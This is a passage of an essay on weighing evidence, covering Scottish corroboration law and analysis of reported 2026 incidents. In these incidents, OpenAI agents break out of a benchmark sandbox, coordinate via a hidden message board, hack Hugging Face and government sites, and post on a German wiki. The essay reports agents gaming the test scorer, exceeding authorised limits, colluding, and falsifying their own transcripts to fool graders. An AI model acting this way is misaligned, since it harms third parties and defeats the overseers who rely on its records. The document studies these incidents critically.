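Opponents point out that the rule can deny a remedy to people whom every juror would have believed, because the attacker chose a moment when nobody else was there. In 2011 Lord Carloway, who later led the 2023 and 2024 decisions as Scotland's senior judge, recommended abolishing the rule, but the government dropped the plan. Barclay suggests in *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus* that he has now, in one sense, achieved his aim. In *Criminal court*, Fraser (2023) saw the first decision as applying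 established principles rather than as revolutionary.

A complainant can also sue in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. Scottish prosecutors dropped a rape case against a footballer over events in 2011, but a civil judge later ordered him and a teammate, who both denied rape, to pay £100,000 in damages. The woman has since asked the appeal court to let her prosecute the footballer privately, according to Head Topics' *Court Hears David Goodwillie Rape Prosecution Decision Was Erroneous*.

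### Counting sources or weighing them

Carloway wrote in 2024 that the main protection against wrongful conviction is the requirement to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, rather than the number of sources. The mine figures support this. Reports from two people as angry as the engineer, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, have a combined ratio of about 3.2 even if they are fully independent. The supervisor's report alone has a ratio of 20. An editor who insists on two sources would therefore reject the supervisor's story and print one with weaker evidence.

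But the person weighing the evidence may want a particular answer. The supervisor's ratio of 20 depends heavily on the journalist's guess at how likely he was to make a false admission. A reporter who has spent three months on a story can easily guess too low without noticing. She can also underestimate the losses by telling herself that a false story wouldn't hurt the company much. Her guesses don't affect a rule that requires two people who each saw the bodies, or one such person and a record the company couldn't alter.

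People can get around a rule of this kind by changing what counts as a source. Dunlop makes roughly this complaint about the Scottish courts. The analysts who believed Curveball had three other sources, so his story would have passed a simple count. A count would have helped only if someone had been required to exclude the source already known to be a fabricator and to ask what each of the others had seen.

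For findings that would do serious harm if false, it is probably best to weigh the evidence and also require a fixed minimum. Before her interviews, the journalist can write down how sure she needs to be and what she will accept as a second source, and an editor with no stake in the story can hold her to both. The minimum should not apply to opening an inquiry, because a company could then prevent one by frightening all but one witness.

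### A ladder of claims

Deciding whether a story is true usually means answering several questions, each of which needs its own finding. The United Nations guidance separates whether an event took place from who was responsible and why it happened. Claims about a concealed event can be roughly ordered, from whether it occurred to the motives of the people involved.

| Claim | The mine | Sverdlovsk |
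|---|---|---|
| The event occurred | The company admits a collapse | Both governments accepted that people had died of anthrax |
| How large it was | At least seven dead by the ambulance log, probably more than ten | At least 66 dead, but the amount of anthrax released is unknown |
| Who or what caused it | The roof fell, for reasons nobody has established | Spores from Compound 19, but who let them out is unproved |
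| Who knew, and when | The engineer alleges a written warning, which the company denies | Yeltsin said the KGB had admitted the cause, but gave no details |
| Why they acted | Unknown | Unknown |

Evidence that settles one claim may have no bearing on another. The ambulance log is the best evidence of the number of dead at the hospital, but it can't show whether the owner ignored a warning or never received one. The wind records from Sverdlovsk airport helped to trace the spores to a military compound but could not show who had left a filter out. DNA can prove that two people had sex without showing whether both consented. A witness's reliability can also vary by claim. The supervisor's word is good evidence of the death toll but poor evidence of who gave the order.

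Doubts also add up along the ladder. If the journalist is 90% sure of each of the five claims, given that the earlier ones are true, her whole account has a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of being right. Every paragraph of her article could meet her standard even though the whole article is only slightly more likely than not to be correct.

As a reporter moves from what happened to who knew about it, a mistake tends to do more harm and the evidence gets thinner. If she reports twelve deaths when there were eleven, she can print a correction, but if she wrongly reports that the owner knew the roof was about to fall, she has accused him of letting men die. If she thinks making that false accusation is 19 times as bad as leaving out a true one, she needs to be 95% sure before she publishes it. The engineer's accusation and the company's denial have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which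 would raise her confidence from 50% to only 59%. She can publish the death toll once she is more than 90% sure of it, and report the warning as something the engineer alleges and the company denies.

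## How outside researchers reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. But some of the problems had no solution, and many agents given one looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, and between July 11 and 13 hundreds of them took part in an attack that reached Hugging Face's production systems.

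Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but said the company did not know which model was behind it. The attribution came from OpenAI. According to its technical report, staff following up an alert in their own systems on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

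Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Two inquiries that started from opposite ends are unlikely to have found all three by chance. OpenAI also had strong reason to wish the agents were someone else's, so its admission leaves little doubt that they were its own.

Outsiders had a much harder time establishing what the agents had done and why, because OpenAI held nearly all the evidence. The company invited three researchers to come and look at it.

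### The terms of the review

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. It sets out the terms:

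- OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. Nearly everything the reviewers read came from July 7 or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part and how the agents reasoned, cooperated and concealed what they did. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed.
- The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat.
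- The reviewers could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.
- They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

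The reviewers negotiated a way to limit the damage from OpenAI's right to redact, which looks like the worst of these terms. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty to appear word for word, so the published version paraphrases others in special brackets. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

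Milgrom's salesman could not profit from silence if the buyer knew he was holding something back. The brackets and the statement have some of the same effect because they show readers where the gaps are. Readers still have to trust the reviewers' judgment of what was important.

The reviewers also did much of their writing after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look anything up. For example, they describe one agent that seemed to agree to sacrifice its own chance of success to help the others. They added this account after they had left, so they could not confirm that the agent went through with it.

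### How the evidence grew

The reviewers' main evidence was transcripts and a copy of the main message board. A transcript is the stored record of one agent's written reasoning, messages and actions. The message board was a storage area where about 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files for each other.

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and part of the board. The reviewers asked for more and received another 200 or so transcripts and the full board late in their first visit. On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems.

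That is a sensible way to find out how a break-in worked, but not how typical the intruders were, because the search would probably miss an agent that saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. The autopsy photographs that Soviet doctors showed Meselson had a similar weakness.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models, dated July 7 to 13, that contained the text identifying the board's messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, and brought the total to about 1,300. Outsiders can tell from the search rule what it would miss, such as agents that communicated only elsewhere. The reviewers could also use this set to calculate that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack joined in. They could not have calculated such a rate from the first set, because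 OpenAI had picked it by looking for participants.

An appendix to the report describes what the reviewers believed at each stage.

| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the agents' activity covered | What the reviewers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | About 30% | More about how agents reasoned over ethical limits, but not how well they were organised |
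| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Over 90% | Agents ran large joint projects, and at least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries |

The falsified entries are the most important change. The reviewers had already searched the smaller set for deception without finding them. A report published in the first week of August would have treated the transcripts as reliable.

The reviewers also corrected a misreading of a word that kept appearing in the messages. It had looked like the name of a project stage but referred to an agent, usually one that had issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits to having wrongly assumed, even earlier, that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were probably garbled.

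The reviewers had to persist to get the larger set. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said they could also go ahead with what they had if the report described its limits. OpenAI chose to go ahead because collecting the rest would take substantial time. To estimate how much they were missing, the reviewers then took 100 messages at random from the board. They found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an author in their transcripts.

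OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for matches it had missed, and invited the reviewers back to see a fuller set. The company deserves some credit for confirming a result that made its evidence look thin. The figure may also have done more to prompt the invitation than the reviewers' general request to see more, because a public report that they had been shown 30% would be harder to leave unanswered.

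### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit the reviewers ran the test again with the larger set. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between July 7 and 13 and had an AI model search the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For another six it found the agent responsible but not the action, and for one it found nothing. (The table in the report lists seven under the middle heading, so its rows add up to 101.)

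Agents posted some of the six messages after their transcripts broke off. One agent posted two of the six during a stretch of work that a system reset later wiped from its record. It then found them on the board and noted that it did not remember writing them.

The reviewers concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. If the true share had been exactly 95%, the chance of finding at most one message without an author would have been

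$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$$

or about 4%. So the sample supports "over 95%" fairly well, though "well over" goes a little beyond it. The estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity is looser. Finding 93 exact actions out of 100 is compatible with anything from about 86% to 97%.

This is good evidence that the transcripts match the board. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of agents that wrote a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 sampled messages would have had no author in the transcripts. The chance of finding at most one such message would have been roughly 1 in 3,000.

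But OpenAI also supplied the board. If it had deleted those agents' messages there too, the sample would have looked just as complete. The result is about as likely from a developer that trimmed both sets to match as from an honest one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

There is no sign that OpenAI deleted messages from the board, and deletions would have been difficult to hide. Agents read each other's messages, so a deleted message would survive in the transcripts of every agent that had read it. At one point the reviewers built a list of messages from the transcripts alone and found about 110,000, well above the number on the board. They attributed most of the surplus to messages that agents tried to post but could not, for instance because they were too long. That is plausible, but deletions would also leave a surplus, so it would be worth tracing a sample of the unmatched messages.

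Agents, as well as OpenAI, might have removed material from the board. By July 19 agents had administrator access to the system that held it, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The reviewers found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that the copy had been materially altered.

The check also covers only the main board. Agents used several other channels, including one that was active five hours before the main board existed. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same storage system. The reviewers' understanding was consistent with this estimate, but they had not investigated it carefully.

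Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions without OpenAI's help. An observer could draw 100 of those at random and look for them in the transcripts. This would be a better test because it would compare OpenAI's data with records that OpenAI never controlled.

### Unreliable witnesses

A complete set of transcripts can still contain false information. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, an agent had falsified part of its own record, so the transcript shows a different command or result from the real one. The count is a minimum because the reviewers' search missed some cases that they found by other means.

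All the falsifications the reviewers found were small and easy to spot. In one, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL", and the computer appears to print "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agents were testing a technique, and an agent that had mastered it would not leave such a label, so better forgeries could have gone unnoticed. The reviewers say that if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgery, they would expect to see some forgeries of intermediate quality, and they saw none. They also noticed no messages in which agents announced that they had learned to forge output perfectly, though they had not looked thoroughly. These findings make extensive forgery less likely but do not rule it out.

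The agents' motive is a better guide to how far to trust their transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, though OpenAI had not set up such a scorer. An agent with that belief has a reason to pretend it solved its own problem honestly, but much less reason to invent or hide a part in the attack on Hugging Face. A reader can therefore trust the transcripts more about the attack.

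The agents also discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, which they seem to have made little effort to disguise. One wrote that an attack on outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its peers were doing it. People usually believe an admission like that in a diary, and an agent's reasoning is probably similarly good evidence, as long as the agent does not expect to be judged on it.

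Reading all the transcripts was the harder problem, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the three researchers had six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reviewers worried that the model summarising the agents' actions might favour the agents, as an investigator might worry if the only available interpreter were a colleague of the suspects. In one example, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers had a second copy of the model check the summary, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the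 other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

Other errors were more ordinary. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers caught no outright lies but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

How much this matters depends on the finding. If the model matches a particular message to a particular agent, a person can open the transcript and check. In the early test, the known errors were missed matches rather than invented ones, since the reviewers' model matched three of the 15 messages to agents and OpenAI's closer search matched six. Checking the model's findings about what most agents wanted requires much more reading. The reviewers had the model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It marked 97 as interested in how the scorer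 worked and 89 as interested in finding solutions, but the reviewers had no time to inspect the labels in detail.

### Three accounts compared

Hugging Face is a resident in this case, an outsider that experienced the effects. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline. The company's staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer outside both companies, which the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. They too used an AI model for the analysis, but one from a different developer, so the two investigations are unlikely to make the same mistakes because of the model.

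| Claim | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Saw it in its own records | Saw it in transcripts | Admits |
| The attack ended on July 13 | Cut off the access | Saw agents notice that they had lost access | Asserts |
| Hundreds of separate agents took part | Could not easily tell | Counted about 700 | Describes a "collective" |
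| The main aim | To steal the test's solutions | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions |
| No critical steps took place between June 26 and July 6 | Could not know | Saw one transcript | Asserts |
| OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | Could not know | Outside the scope | Asserts |

The first two rows are the best supported, because evidence from Hugging Face and evidence from OpenAI separately confirm them. The reviewers' transcripts show agents trying to work out why credentials had stopped working, at about the time Hugging Face says it shut the agents out.

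The outsider's view in the third row was limited. Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent", as if there had been only one. A victim's records show what someone did to its computers, but they may look much the same whether one agent or 700 did it.

The accounts' close agreement on some times is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers put the first successful attempt to run commands on Hugging Face's machines at about 16:00 on July 11 and OpenAI puts it at 16:07, but both times come from OpenAI's data. The reviewers also say they relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. Hugging Face cites OpenAI for how the agents got out of their test environment, so OpenAI is really the only source on that subject.

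The accounts still differ in small ways. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 working credentials on July 10, while the reviewers mention two. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on July 9, six hours before OpenAI says the first commands ran on the outside computer. The companies may be counting different kinds of action. Honest parties working separately would likely produce differences of this size, which suggest that nobody edited the accounts to match.

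The accounts disagree more about motive, though all three say that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face saw the agents taking files related to the benchmark and naturally inferred that they wanted the answers. The reviewers could read the agents' reasoning and judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The reviewers were better placed to know, but those shares come from the model's labels, and the reviewers note that the two motives often blurred together.

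Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". As the victim, Hugging Face has little to gain by playing down an attacker's malice, so his statement is stronger evidence about the agents' intent than OpenAI's similar statements.

Hugging Face says that the agents reached only five datasets belonging to customers, all apparently connected with the benchmark. Both Hugging Face and OpenAI would like Hugging Face's customers to believe this, so their interests do not conflict over the damage as they do over blame. The review did not cover the extent of the breach. The claim may well be correct, but no informant with a reason to dispute it has checked it.

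OpenAI also writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the reviewers found falsified results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be true if the monitors read a different record. In that case, comparing that record with the 96 transcripts would show exactly what the agents had falsified, and might reveal cases the reviewers missed. If the monitors read the same transcripts, OpenAI's claim is hard to defend. The reviewers could not raise this point because they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

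Several other claims rest on OpenAI's word:

- It wiped the earlier message board on July 6.
- It gave the reviewers the transcripts unredacted. They saw no sign of redaction.
- It never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity.
- The monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Many employees would know whether the first three are true, so a false statement about them would be risky. The last is a prediction about a system the company has an interest in praising, and outsiders would need to test it.

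### What OpenAI kept out of scope

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13. The formal review period began on June 26, but the article is right in practice, because the reviewers saw only one transcript from before July 7. The events most awkward for OpenAI's management happened before that date.

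Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the warning signs from OpenAI's report. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal system as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that somebody had taken over that system with administrator powers. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later.

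These admissions damage OpenAI, so they are probably true, but they may be incomplete. Only OpenAI has described who knew what in those weeks, and the review's terms kept outsiders from asking whether there was more. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for containing essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words and none of its employees' reasoning. Without the employees' reasoning, a reader cannot tell whether the decision to carry on was a reasonable misjudgment or a careless one.

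The account also has a gap within the agreed dates. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The reviewers do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. This may have been a routine technical event, but if a person stopped them, it would be useful to know the reason, because OpenAI says it did not detect the activity that prompted its response until a week later.

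The other criticism is that the reviewers depended on the company they were reviewing, which METR itself acknowledges in a footnote. Its work relies on good relationships with AI developers. The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also suggested changes beyond redactions, and the reviewers adjusted some of the emphasis and tone in response, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

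The footnote is a statement against interest, since any critic can quote it. Readers can also use it to decide which claims to discount. The report calls OpenAI very forthcoming and the review an excellent precedent. If OpenAI had been open with them, the reviewers would almost certainly have said so. If its cooperation had been grudging, they might still have written something similar half the time to preserve future access, so the praise has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Wanting future access gives them no reason to invent 96 falsified transcripts or overstate the limitations of their own review, so those parts of the report deserve more trust.

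The reviewers also depended on OpenAI in practical ways. On their first visit, OpenAI capped how much text they could put through its model each minute, and by the third it had raised the cap tenfold. The increase helped them greatly, but a company that wanted a shallower review could have kept the original cap without refusing any request. Some people propose compulsory investigations for this reason. Invited reviewers can also examine only the incidents that a developer chooses to show them, and outsiders learned of one incident, involving a German wiki, without any invitation.

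## How public traces and employees exposed an undisclosed OpenAI incident

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. People had edited it only about 20 times in the decade before AI agents found it. Between May 24 and July 2, 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing posted there thousands of times, sharing links, answers and advice about a timed web-search task. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet but not to write on it.

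OpenAI did not disclose the incident. On September 4, a group of researchers published their findings at collusion.wiki. The same day, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, added testimony from unnamed people who knew how the company had handled it. The invited review of the Hugging Face attack would have missed the episode, because Wijk and colleagues studied a period beginning June 26, four days after most of the activity on the wiki had ended.

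### What each source could know

Two of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, told Reuters they came across the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They could read almost everything the agents had written, because the wiki keeps its edit history even after somebody deletes a page. It saves only edits of more than 64 characters, so a few deleted pages are lost. Server logs showed which internet addresses had edited or opened each page. But the researchers couldn't see the agents' private reasoning, which OpenAI holds, or tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

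Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Thomas Larsen, a third member of the group, co-wrote a well-known forecast about the dangers of AI. Finding misbehaving agents draws attention to their cause. But they released the posts for anyone to check, so their motives matter little in judging whether the agents wrote them and more in judging how the researchers interpret them. That interpretation includes their use of the word "collude", which they define as cooperating to gain an advantage in a way the developer did not intend.

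News reports gave different totals. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, and EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* gave 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. collusion.wiki now lists about 17,000 edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts in all. All of these figures come from the same researchers, who added more sites after publication, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

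The site's moderator noticed first. Willison dates the first clean-up to June 2, three months before the story broke, and says the moderator was removing spam. On June 19 an agent posted a warning that somebody seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order. The moderator was a resident in the sense used here, with no apparent stake in who was responsible. The moderator could see that something was flooding the wiki but not who was running it. The clean-up would have destroyed much of the evidence on a site that kept no history.

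Reuters also consulted outside experts. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge compared the messages to those of an underground network. These experts could help readers understand the posts, but they were looking at evidence the researchers had found, so they were not a second source on who had run the agents.

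OpenAI could have answered nearly every question but had the most to lose by doing so. Before publication, a spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share. Withholding the report made it harder for OpenAI to fit its answers to the evidence, but denied it a chance to correct mistakes.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

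Another company might have run its own models, or an OpenAI customer might have run OpenAI's models on rented computers. Either explanation would have cleared OpenAI of running the agents, but strong evidence against the first can be almost useless against the second.

About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, and other developers' models sometimes claim to come from OpenAI, probably because they learned from text in which chatbots say this. A hoaxer could also have used these names, but would have had to keep up the hoax under more than 3,700 names for six weeks, on a site with almost no readers. A customer's agents would be about as likely as OpenAI's own to pick these names, since they would be copies of the same models.

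On DseWiki, 98.5% of edits came from IP addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but anyone can rent computers there. The researchers consider OpenAI the leading AI company that relies most on Azure, so the addresses are moderately good evidence that the edits didn't come from another leading AI company, but weak evidence that they didn't come from a customer renting Azure computers.

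The logs contained a better clue to whose model wrote the posts. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from addresses that OpenAI publicly lists for a tool its models use to open web pages. The site received 380,901 requests from those addresses in June. If another company's models had written the posts, ChatGPT users would have had to keep opening obscure pages on a dormant wiki just after someone changed them.

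Starting on June 21, visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI browsed the site the way people do. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to employees only because their behaviour was similar, so 13 is the safer number. Employees might have visited even if OpenAI were not responsible, perhaps because the moderator had complained or a customer seemed to be misusing the models. Without a reason like these, it is hard to see how they would have found the wiki.

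The agents stopped posting on June 22, a day after the first of these visits, having posted on 26 of the previous 30 days. If the stop was unrelated to the visits and equally likely on any of those 30 days, the chance that it would fall on the day of the first visit or the day after was about 1 in 15. Similar traffic through an unrelated web service collapsed on the same day, according to a later study by the AI research lab Transluce. The moderator of a German wiki, whose deletions might also have driven the agents away, could not have caused that collapse, so somebody had probably switched the agents off. OpenAI could have done this by ending its own run or by cutting off a customer. A few agents were back on July 1 and 2.

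The table gives invented likelihood ratios for each clue, comparing a run by OpenAI itself with each rival explanation.

| Clue | Ratio against another company | Ratio against a customer of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 4 | 1 |
| Azure addresses | 3 | 2 |
| Requests from OpenAI's page-opening tool | 50 | 1 |
| Visits from OpenAI's own addresses | 10 | 2 |
| Stop a day after the first visit | 5 | 1 |
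| All five | 30,000 | 4 |

The figure of 30,000 is certainly too precise, but another company would remain an unlikely explanation even if the true figure were 300. The customer explanation is much harder to rule out, because a ratio of 4 against it only lowers its probability from 50% to 20%.

The researchers had other reasons to doubt that a customer was responsible. Running so many agents for six weeks would have been expensive, the researchers could not find the task among public tests, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. If these facts together are ten times as likely with an internal run as with a customer's, the probability that OpenAI ran the agents itself rises to about 98%.

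OpenAI then confirmed its role in a post on X, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). By then a denial would have been hard to sustain, so the company deserves little credit for candour. The admission is still nearly conclusive evidence of its role, as was its admission about the Hugging Face attack.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

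The logs are the best evidence on timing, and show that people at OpenAI were looking at the agents' pages on June 21, about 11 weeks before the story became public and more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On one day shortly after the agents stopped, 33 of the suspected employee addresses visited the wiki. The news had probably spread within the company by then, although one person can use several addresses.

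An address doesn't show who the visitor was, what they understood or whether they told a manager. Reuters' two unnamed sources said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. The sources and the logs don't necessarily conflict, because engineers could have stopped the agents in June without senior officials hearing of it until August. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when.

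OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, similar to others it had already shared. This is plausible, since a flooded wiki looks much less serious than a break-in. But after the story came out, the company had an obvious reason to remember the incident as minor, so its explanation would be more convincing if it released a document from June that classified the incident this way.

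Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This denial covers only the legal team and one incident, so it could be true even if other colleagues resisted the broader inquiry.

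Any of those four people who still worked at OpenAI were risking their jobs, though anonymity reduced the risk. Some may also have argued for the wider inquiry and lost, which would give them a grievance like the dismissed engineer's in the mine example. It also matters whether each saw the resistance directly. Suppose each account has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the company's denial has a ratio of 0.81, the figure used earlier for the mining company. Starting at even odds, four independent accounts and the denial give a probability of about 98%. If all four people heard about the resistance from one colleague, their accounts count as one and the probability is about 71%. Readers can't tell which case applies, so the claim is best reported as an allegation that OpenAI partly denies.

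The allegation also became stronger when it was retold. Nolan's article described Reuters' sources as OpenAI employees who said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Reuters had called them people familiar with the matter, and had reported secrecy and resistance to a wider inquiry, but not that anybody had pressured the sources. Nolan was only retelling Reuters' story, so the stronger wording is not evidence from a second source.

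### What OpenAI had told Congress and the European Commission

Twenty-nine members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter on August 10 with 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In question 13, they asked how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary. The wiki fits that description because the agents were not supposed to write on the internet. It fits question 18 less well, because that question covered actions like breaching other companies' internal systems or copying their proprietary information.

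OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter on September 2 that OpenAI had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. The footnote might refer to the wiki or to other agent activity in those months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, called the reply a cover-up. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to say whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan's claim is easier to support. OpenAI left out the wiki when a question plainly covered it, but the footnote shows that it did not tell Congress there was nothing else. Proving a deliberate cover-up would require showing that the people who wrote or approved the reply knew about the wiki. Reuters' sources make that likely but do not prove it.

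The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German site. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe. The answer depends on when the report arrived, which the Commission's spokesman would not say, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. If OpenAI filed it in August, it was telling a European regulator what it kept from Congress, but if it filed on September 5, it was only reacting to the news. The filing date would also establish, from a record outside OpenAI's control, the latest the company could have learned of the incident.

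Euractiv's later article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* is about RubyGems, a software repository where researchers found other agent activity. It reports, also citing a Commission spokesman, that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. Despite the apparent contradiction with the Commission's earlier statement, both can be true because they concern different activity.

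### Transluce's search for earlier activity

Transluce looked for the same agents in a different public record, urlquery.net. People use this security service to check suspicious web addresses, and it publishes many of the results. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found about 30,000 checks, dated from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents.

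Cable and colleagues divided their evidence into higher and moderate confidence. From March 6 on, they saw what looked like agents trying one approach after another to retrieve data for a task. They called the November evidence weaker and were less sure that the same agents were involved, because the requests were simpler. They said their evidence was consistent with the agents having learned the behaviour during training, but did not prove it.

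They also found attempts to hack three providers of public data. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more, using records from a Portuguese web archive as well. None of the five seems to have succeeded.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Evidence of a link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | May 25–26 | No direct link to the DseWiki agents |
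| Data USA, a statistics site | May 28 | Same targets, tactics and timing as the DseWiki agents |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | Over 10,000 requests with a tag beginning "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Same targets, tactics and timing as the DseWiki agents |

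A shared target can be poor evidence of who ran the agents. The data on the Education Department's site matches a question in a public test that Google created, which any developer could have given to its agents. The tag is better evidence, but like the names on the wiki, it is only a label the agents gave themselves.

The owners of the government sites did not confirm a compromise. The Education Department said it had seen no effect on its services. Canada said it knew of the reports and had no sign of a compromise, while OpenAI said it was reviewing the reports, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

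The confirmation in Australia was much stronger, but it concerned a different system. On the day Transluce published its first report, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Mint reported that the government described one case in detail, a June 18 break-in at a Medicare statistics portal in which an agent reached non-public files. Officials said the portal held no individual medical records. Transluce had found an attempt on the health institute's site two or three days after that break-in.

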